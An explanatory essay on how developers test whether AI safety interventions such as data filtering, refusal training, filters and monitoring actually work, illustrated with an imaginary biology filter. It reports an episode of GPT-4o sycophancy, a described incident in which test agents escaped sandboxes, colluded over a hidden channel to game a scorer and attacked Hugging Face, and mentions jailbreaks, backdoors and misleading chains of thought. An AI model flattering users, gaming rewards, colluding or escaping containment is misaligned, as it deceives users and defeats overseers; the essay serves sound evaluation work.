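# Testing whether safety interventions in advanced AI systems work

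## Safety interventions and the tests used to check them

A safety intervention is any measure meant to reduce harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The most capable systems are large language models, which write text and code and increasingly act on a user's behalf. Their developers rely on several interventions at once. Some, called safeguards, aim to stop people from misusing the system. Others address unintended failures, such as a model misleading the person it is helping. A safety evaluation is an empirical test of what a model or system does, or could do, that is relevant to harm.

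Here, "model" means the trained network. "System" means what the public uses, which is the model together with its filters, tools, monitoring and access rules.

A hypothetical company is about to release a general assistant, which it expects biology students and laboratory staff to use heavily. It worries that someone could use the assistant to help make a dangerous virus, so it adds a biology filter. The filter is a second, smaller model that reads every request and draft answer and blocks whatever it classifies as help with a biological weapon.

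### From training data to access rules

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage known as pretraining. In the earliest safety intervention, developers remove documents on a dangerous subject from this collection so that the model never acquires the related capability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of documents and some on a filtered one. To filter out "dual-use" biology, knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons, they removed documents containing two or more keywords from a list of suspect terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In one version, a trained classifier also reviewed the flagged documents in a later training stage and restored those it judged harmless. The filtered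 models did poorly on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted learning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. But they could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes plants, animals and people), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. However, a filtering mistake may show only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may require training the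 model again from the beginning, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

After pretraining, developers train the model's conduct, including refusal and honesty. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This training is meant to change how the model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert evidence review published that February, says human approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour. Raters like agreement, so some models have learned to pander to their users, a failure of honesty caused by the training itself. A July 2025 brief on biological misuse from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that a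 modest amount of further training can undo a model's training to refuse. It says that "unlearning", which tries to delete particular knowledge after pretraining, has much the same weakness.

Input and output filters work outside the model and are meant to change what passes between the model and the user. The imaginary company's biology filter is one example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. An attacker can split a malicious request into innocent-looking steps, or spread the steps over several accounts. The biology filter can also block a virologist who has a good reason to ask.

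An abuse monitor looks at what an account has done over weeks, whereas a filter judges a single exchange. The monitor might therefore notice forty individually harmless questions that together add up to a dangerous recipe. It is meant to help the developer discover misuse and close the account sooner. Developers also monitor the model itself, for example by reading its "chain of thought", the working it writes out before an answer. This catches some misbehaviour, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model trained to produce a chain of thought free of signs of misbehaviour can learn to write a misleading one.

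Access limits restrict who can use a capability. A developer may release a system to a small, closely observed group before giving more people access, or require proof of identity before unlocking advanced biology capabilities. Supervision gets harder as the group grows, and people can use stolen identities to pass the identity check. Neither measure does much for an open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or monitoring. The only safeguards left are then those built in during training.

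Each of these measures can fail, so developers combine them, an approach called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it with using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against an infection. It works well only if the layers fail independently. If the same rewording of a request gets past both the trained refusals and the biology filter, the two layers provide less protection than the company expects.

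### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

Tests of an AI system check what the model can do, what it tends to do, or whether a safeguard works.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition of capability from philosophy: a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Under this definition, a refusal gives no evidence about capability, because the model did not try. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024), testers looking for the upper limit of capability therefore use a version that can follow instructions but does not yet have guardrails, and they may give it tools, better prompts and extra training. How far they go should depend on the threat model, a description of who could cause which harm and how. For example, someone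 who has stolen the model can modify it in ways that an ordinary customer cannot.

Propensity is what the system tends to do with the capabilities it has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, explains that propensity needs its own measurement because the likelihood of harm depends on both capability and propensity. Suppose the imaginary assistant can place orders for a laboratory. A propensity test might give it a spending limit and a supplier who is out of stock, then count how often it overspends and how often it reports an order it never placed. Neither failure involves an attacker or any content that the biology filter is meant to block.

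In a safeguard test, evaluators restore the protection and check whether it works. The Frontier Model Forum recommends running this test after the mitigations are in place, and again whenever the training data or the mitigations change, the model gets more training or a new tool, or someone builds the model into a larger system.

A capability test and a safeguard test can give very different results for the same assistant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose specialists write 200 questions about the difficult steps in working with dangerous viruses.

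| Version of the assistant | How the testers ask | Useful answers | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training, filter off | Plainly | 150 of 200 (75%) | Capability |
| Complete system, filter on | Plainly | 8 of 200 (4%) | Safeguard, against a naive user |
| Complete system, filter on | In disguise, one attempt per question | 90 of 200 (45%) | Safeguard, against a skilled attacker |

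The 45% is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. The underlying model has the same knowledge in the third row as in the first. A company that published only the 4% would be reporting an accurate figure, but only for people who do not try very hard to obtain that behaviour. A low figure in the second or third row would also mean little without the first row for comparison, because a model without knowledge of virology gives few useful answers with or without a filter.

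Real results show a similar gap between what models know and how well their safeguards hold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best models overtook biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended questions in early 2024, and that their scores kept rising. Yet the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method of evading safeguards that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system they examined. One system took ten minutes of expert time to jailbreak with a publicly known technique, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

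The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a general science benchmark and their resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097, meaning that differences in scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to the effort that companies put into their defences.

Failing a safety test is more informative than passing one, because a dangerous answer proves that the system can give it, while a safe answer may only mean that the testers asked badly. The 2025 Singapore Consensus cites a system whose developers learned after its release that it would explain how to build a bomb if asked in Morse code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the earlier edition's conclusion that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability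 or behaviour.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and human studies

Evaluators have three common ways of collecting the evidence, and they can turn most of them to more than one of the questions above.

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare different models, or the same model at different times. The 200 virus questions would be one. But benchmark scores can mislead, as Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) shows with an example from the company's own work. Some of its models scored zero on a social bias benchmark, which is the score of a perfectly unbiased model. After a colleague who had helped write the benchmark asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, Anthropic found that they were not. Used this way, the benchmark lacked construct validity, meaning that it did not measure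 the property it was said to measure.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail. It suits the biology filter well because a red team can change tactics mid-conversation, unlike a fixed list of questions. The results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes most exercises for stopping as soon as the system produces harmful text, without testing whether a person could use the text or could have done as well with a web search.

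In an uplift study, researchers give one group the AI system and another group ordinary resources, then compare how well each does at a task. The UK AI Security Institute ran one in which non-experts had to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI models as in the group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This comparison did not measure the other skills needed to carry out a protocol in the laboratory.

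### Google DeepMind's holistic evaluation report

The idea of joining these tests into one programme, under the name "holistic", goes back to a Google DeepMind report from April 2024. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the laboratory tested its first Gemini models, especially the largest, Gemini Ultra.

Their first proposal was to put established and emerging harms in one framework. Established harms include privacy violations, biased portrayals of social groups and dangers to children. Emerging ones include AI-assisted production of bioweapons. Different research communities had studied the two kinds of harm, often with little contact, but Weidinger and colleagues argued that measuring them involves largely the same work. At the imaginary company, the people who test whether the assistant stereotypes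 its users and the people who test its biology filter both need good prompts, reliable scoring and access to the model before release, and they can share them.

The report's most useful distinction is between development evaluations and assurance evaluations. The team building a model runs development evaluations regularly and uses the scores to improve the next version. Assurance evaluations use prompts that the team has never had access to, and they inform the decision on release. Keeping the two separate addresses contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If engineers tune a biology filter every week against the same 500 requests, it will get very good at blocking those 500. A separate group testing it on 500 unseen requests might find that it blocks 80% of them, compared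 with the 98% the engineers were seeing. The release decision should use the 80% figure.

Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing at several points because of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people understand a technology's effects best after it has spread, when it is hard to change. Tests during training come early enough to influence the model but can only pick up hints of later harm. Tests near release and afterwards measure the harm more accurately but leave fewer ways to fix it. At Google, this later work included adding safety classifiers, having trusted testers try products, launching gradually and following user feedback.

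The report also argues for using outside evaluators, who can check the developer's own results, look for gaps in its tests and assess "the efficacy of mitigation strategies". For the imaginary company, this last task means having outsiders attack a biology filter they didn't build. The developer has to provide early access, computing power and engineers' time. Weidinger and colleagues state that outside testing of Gemini produced insights that would have been hard to get otherwise, but they don't list those insights or print test scores. The report is the developer's own account of its methods, and readers can't judge from it how well any particular safeguard worked.

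It describes itself as "only a snapshot in time", and it is now dated. It concentrates on core models and treats tests for images, audio and languages other than English as gaps still to fill. It says little about agents that carry out long tasks with specialist software, which had become a separate concern by July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a biological design tool may together have capabilities that evaluators miss when they test each alone. If the imaginary company connects its assistant to such a tool a year after launch, the old 75% figure no longer describes what the assistant can do, and the biology filter, built for questions and answers, may have to process protein sequences for the first time.

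## Why a safety intervention needs its own test

When a company announces a safety measure, it usually describes what it did. It trained the model to refuse, say, or it added a filter. Whether the measure reduced harm is a separate claim, and it takes separate evidence. The argument for testing that claim directly has four premises:

1. Developers optimise interventions against proxies for harm, meaning things they can measure that stand in for the harm itself.
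2. An intervention can suppress a symptom and leave its cause in place.
3. An intervention that worked on one model may fail on a more capable one.
4. Developers have reasons to believe in their own fixes.

If these claims are true, a developer can apply an intervention exactly as designed, not get the result it wanted, and may not notice. So evidence that a developer applied an intervention doesn't show that the intervention worked.

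That conclusion is a little too strong. If refusal training had reduced misuse of a company's last ten models, there would be some reason to expect the same training to work on the eleventh. But that confidence would come from the tests on the earlier ten, and it would be justified only to the extent that the eleventh is like them.

### Proxies for harm

Nobody can train a model or a filter on harm directly, so developers use a proxy. At the imaginary company, the proxy is a set of labels that contractors gave to a few thousand sample requests, and engineers tune the biology filter until its outputs match those labels. The data filter that O'Brien and colleagues built used two keywords from a list as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Even an identity check uses a verified name as a proxy for good intentions.

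If a proxy is good, optimising for it does roughly what the developer hoped. But the developer can't tell from the optimisation how good the proxy is. The biology filter, for example, could match every label and still let through a kind of request that the contractors never labelled.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety concern, partly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

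OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

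OpenAI therefore already had a restraint on sycophancy, and it had not removed it. What it lacked was a test of whether the restraint still worked alongside the new signals. Its checks before release covered other things:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, using fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
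| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

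The omission is odd because OpenAI's staff knew about the risk. They had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made that work part of its release process.

The A/B test was a poor substitute for a dedicated test because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to do well on it.

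That left the expert testers, whose doubts were vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had to decide whether these doubts justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update because users who had tried the model were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

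OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account added that OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy and had discounted warnings. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some launches and promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. Neither account includes a sycophancy score from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell from them how much the behaviour changed.

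### Symptoms and causes

That weekend, OpenAI first used a new system prompt to instruct the same model to behave better, which the company says reduced much of the harm. It then replaced the model with the earlier version. If OpenAI had stopped at the new prompt, the tendency it had trained into the model would probably have remained, and could have reappeared in any conversation where the instruction had less influence.

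Refusal training has a similar weakness because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the network. Researchers have also planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue, and found that some survived safety training.

It is sometimes reasonable to stop a behaviour without removing its cause. The biology filter blocks text without changing the assistant behind it, and the company may reasonably accept that as long as the filter is always on. But the cause may remain even when the behaviour has stopped. To find out whether the cause remains, someone has to change the conditions, for example by removing the instruction, rewording the request or setting a much longer task, and see whether the behaviour comes back.

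### More capable models and the Hugging Face incident

A more capable model can defeat a safety measure that worked on earlier models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know what its models could do so that it could choose suitable safeguards for release. OpenAI ran the models with fewer protections than its public systems have, as is common in capability tests.

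Safety therefore depended heavily on containing the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandboxes and assumed they would keep the agents off the internet. It also expected agents with separate tasks to work separately. But the agents reached the internet, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

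Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, and Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel to help one another cheat on the evaluation, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

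OpenAI also concluded that cheating and the agents' failure to give up were main causes. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the channel were among those 198. Training had probably made the problem worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run had sometimes received positive rewards after getting results by unintended methods. The reward was for finishing the task, which was used as a proxy for doing it properly.

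OpenAI had several warnings. In late May a team there noticed an agent using the unauthorised channel, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. The company then resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new channel. The team had repaired the service without changing the agent behaviour that broke it, and the leaders of that response had not understood why the messages mattered.

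OpenAI also found that it had left out existing protections. It had programs that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The evaluations lacked the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI found after the incident could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company estimated that its monitoring system, as it stood in late August, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

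These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, using an incident it had just spent weeks studying. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, they are closer to development evaluations than to assurance evaluations, and they are weak evidence about other kinds of incident. METR and Redwood could not settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned remedies.

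The incident is good but incomplete evidence for the premise about capability. The agents escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown weaknesses, so the earlier validation had not covered what these models could find. But the missing monitors and discounted alerts would have been failings with any model. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of capability with resistance to attack also suggests that more capable models are not always harder to protect. And a safeguard can fail without any change in the model, as several published defences did when other researchers attacked them again.

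By November OpenAI had changed how it tests containment. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that it now evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage from training to release. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its research environment, so the test should get harder as the models improve. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

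### Developers' confidence in their own fixes

The people who build an intervention know more about it than anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they have also spent months on it, and their colleagues may be waiting to launch. These pressures can bias even honest people towards believing that the intervention works. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over the concerns of some testers.

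Developers also have reasons to be careful, because a public failure harms them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training, held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model and published a detailed account of its own errors. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November 2026, alleging that its internal culture puts growth ahead of safety.

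If the developer's confidence is the problem, a second test by the same team won't help much. An outside tester might help, given enough time and access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how outside testers often get little of either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Outside testers also have their own incentives. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of products encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies.

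In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its work from inside the company. Apollo, for instance, is to study whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. Critics said the access fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

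The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR argues that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models and analyse their training data. They could then check the developer's explanation of the cause, on which the choice of remedy depends.

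### Objections to relying on tests

Both cases might seem to count against testing, since GPT-4o passed its checks and OpenAI had validated the sandboxes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but can't establish an upper limit on what it can do, so they should not be the main means of ensuring safety. Mukobi (2024) adds in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* that a finding may change nothing if nobody enforces the commitments attached to it, and that evaluations take money and people from other safety work.

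Alex Mallen, an evaluator at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. But he thinks the findings can still be very meaningful, citing fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

Whether the risk of false assurance is a reason not to run a test depends on the test. If a test could not have detected the failure, and its result still changes the decision, the developer would have been better off without it. The GPT-4o A/B test comes close to this, because the experts' doubts might have carried more weight without its favourable result. In the sandbox case, skipping the validation would not have made the sandboxes any stronger. The error was to rely on them so heavily, so the objection applies only to treating a pass as proof. A developer that tests nothing still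 draws assurance from confidence in its own work, and that assurance can be just as false. Mukobi's point about cost is a reason to drop tests that could not change anyone's decision.

Some researchers would prefer mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Unlike any finite set of tests, such a proof would cover every case the world model describes, including those no tester would think of.

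The main question is whether anyone can write the first two parts for the systems in question. A narrow piece of software such as a sandbox is a plausible candidate, because engineers can state "no connection to the internet" precisely. Sycophancy is much harder to specify because it depends on what a particular person needed to hear, and a slightly wrong specification would be one more proxy. Current practice is a long way from proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as something the company is still "building towards". The paper acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

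If formal guarantees became available, they would replace some tests. People would still have to check by observation that the world model was accurate, since a proof about a simplified sandbox holds only for that sandbox. The proposal is therefore an objection to relying on tests alone, and a good reason to fund research into alternatives.

Another objection is that developers learn more from monitoring a system in use than from testing it before release. The GPT-4o case supports this, since a weekend of ordinary use revealed what the release process had missed. Real users bring up situations that testers don't imagine, and the setting is real.

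But monitoring has gaps of its own, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes several. Monitoring can only find failures that the monitors are able to detect, in the work that users happen to bring. A rare failure may take a long time to appear. When a safeguard blocks an action, the developer learns less about what the model would have done without it. And some failures are too serious to wait for. OpenAI therefore combines monitoring with fixed tests and with auditor agents, which are AI systems that search for misbehaviour by changing the task and trying again. It also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in production, although their behaviour in the two settings differed.

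The case for monitoring is strongest when harm is mild and easy to reverse. A developer could then reasonably spend less on tests before release and start with a small trial. Monitoring is hardest to justify for harms such as help with a biological weapon, where the first detected failure may already be a catastrophe. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so even a problem that lasted a few days could reach many people.

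Monitoring is also a safety intervention, so it needs a test too. The imaginary company could have its staff ask the assistant forty harmless-looking questions over several weeks, from an account that the monitoring team doesn't know about. It would learn whether the abuse monitor detects the pattern, how long that takes, and whether anyone acts on the alert.

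## Stating what success means and choosing the measure

Suppose the imaginary company runs this exercise and the abuse monitor raises an alert on the nineteenth day. The company can judge that result only if it decided beforehand how quickly the monitor should react. Otherwise, the people who built the monitor will be tempted to decide that nineteen days is quick enough. The company can guard against this by writing a success claim before testing, which is a sentence that states what an intervention should achieve, against what threat and by how much.

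### The parts of a success claim

The claim "The biology filter stops people from making weapons" is too vague to test because almost any result is compatible with it. A testable claim has six parts. The table shows these parts, using invented figures, for the biology filter and for training meant to make the assistant honest about the laboratory orders it places.

| Part | Biology filter | Training in honest reporting |
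|---|---|---|
| Harm | Useful help with difficult steps in working with dangerous viruses | Telling the user that an order went through when it did not |
| Actor or cause | A biology graduate who disguises requests but has no special skill in jailbreaking | The model's own tendency to report success, with no attacker |
| System version | Release 2.0, with refusal training and filter on | Release 2.0, connected to the ordering tool |
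| Threshold | At most 5% of attempts succeed | At most 1% of failed orders lead to a false report |
| Conditions | 200 unseen questions in English, one attempt each, through the public app | 1,000 simulated orders that fail for various reasons |
| Refuting result | 16 or more useful answers | 16 or more false reports |

In both tests, a system exactly at its threshold would fail ten times on average. The refuting result is higher than ten because such a system can fail more than ten times by chance. With 200 questions and a true success rate of 5%, an attacker would get 16 or more useful answers only about 4% of the time, and four or fewer about 3% of the time. The company could therefore treat 16 or more as refuting the claim and four or fewer as supporting it. Anything from five to 15 is inconclusive, and the company should decide in advance whether it will then run more questions or count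 the result as a failure.

In the earlier example, disguised requests obtained 90 useful answers out of 200, which would refute the claim. Plain requests obtained only 8 out of 200 (4%), but even that result would fall in the open range. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, so 200 slight variations on ten questions would justify much less confidence.

Evaluators can name the wrong system version without realizing it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log. The same prompts produced refusals through the interface for software developers.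 An evaluator who didn't check the logs could have published a score for Fable 5 that was partly based on Opus 4.8's answers.

Developers often don't say what result would show that their safety claim is wrong. The June 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI concluded that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, though it thought they were "on the cusp" of doing so. o3 did well on one of the four biology tests and matched or beat the experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion.

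The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about a later Anthropic model. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that this and its other evidence fell short of its next biology threshold, but Mowshowitz could not tell what higher number would have reached it. He nevertheless agreed with the decision, and thinks that Anthropic's mostly informal judgments usually turn out well. His point is fair, since no single number captures a biological risk, but a company that relies on judgment can still write down beforehand which results would worry it, so that outsiders have something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies organise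 their work around trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

### The UK procedure for safeguards

A developer writing a success claim can often start from its own usage rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which introduces a 2025 paper on misuse safeguards, sets out a five-step procedure that begins with those rules.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a rule such as "users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model" into a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. It also names the threat actors it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
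2. **Write a safeguards plan.** System safeguards, such as the biology filter, stop someone who has access from obtaining harmful behaviour. Access safeguards, such as an identity check, keep threat actors out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model.
3. **Document the evidence.** The developer can use red teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks, on single safeguards or on all of them together. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
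4. **Plan regular reassessment.** A safeguard that is strong enough at launch may fail when someone discovers a new jailbreak.
5. **Decide whether this is enough.** The developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification. The institute sees value in showing it to outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version.

For the imaginary company, the first step would turn the rule "users must not seek help with biological weapons" into a requirement that engineers can fail to meet. This would make the company responsible for a result instead of placing a duty on users. The procedure also makes it harder to adjust the requirement afterwards to fit the evidence. But each developer sets its own requirements, so a company with lax ones could complete all five steps and still have weak safeguards. The procedure covers only misuse, not the claim about honest reporting,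 although the same order of work would suit that claim too. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes guidance for third-party evaluators, likewise puts choosing objectives before designing the test.

### Arguing that a test measures the right thing

A company can write a precise claim and then test something else. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends judging safety evaluations by two questions from graduate-school journal clubs, which are what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports.

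*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract property they can only measure through stand-ins. Accuracy on a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is decent evidence that a system can do textbook algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability.

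Salaudeen and colleagues would have an evaluator ask of any claim whether it concerns a criterion or a construct, whether it is about the property the test measured or a different one, and whether the test supports it directly or only through an intermediate construct. "The filter blocked 192 of these 200 plain requests" is about a criterion that the test measured directly. "The filter will block similar requests from the public" extends the result to new people and new wording. "The filter keeps people from getting help with biological weapons" is about a construct, and needs the most evidence.

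That evidence comes in five forms, which Salaudeen and colleagues take from psychological testing. The last column applies them to the biology filter.

| Form of validity | Question | Evidence the company could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Virologists list the difficult steps and check that the questions include each one |
| Criterion | Do its scores agree with a trusted measure, or predict later outcomes? | A comparison with expert red teaming, and later with misuse found after launch |
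| Construct | Does it measure the intended property, and only that? | Specialists confirm that answers scored as useful would really help someone |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The same test in other languages and through other products |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A check on whether engineers have begun tuning the filter to the test |

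No single check is enough to complete the argument, but a test that fails one check may still support a narrower claim. For example, if the 200 questions leave out an important laboratory technique, the company can still make a claim about the techniques the questions cover.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests arguably missed physical obstacles, such as the practical skill that laboratory work requires, and Epoch thinks settling the matter will probably require studies of people doing physical work. But the results did make the danger plausible, and Epoch considered that enough to largely justify Anthropic's stricter precautions, even without proof of the danger.

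Problems with construct validity also arise outside biology. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks from 445 articles at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They warn that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the property it is supposed to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims, misdirected research and badly grounded policy, and they provide a checklist for designing new benchmarks. They reviewed published research, so their findings are only indirect evidence about the private tests that companies use to decide on releases.

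OpenAI found a link between test scores and behaviour in production, which is evidence of predictive validity. This supports using those scores to rank models, but not assuming that a 2% failure rate in the test means a 2% failure rate in use.

### Anthropic's recommendations and the self-harm example

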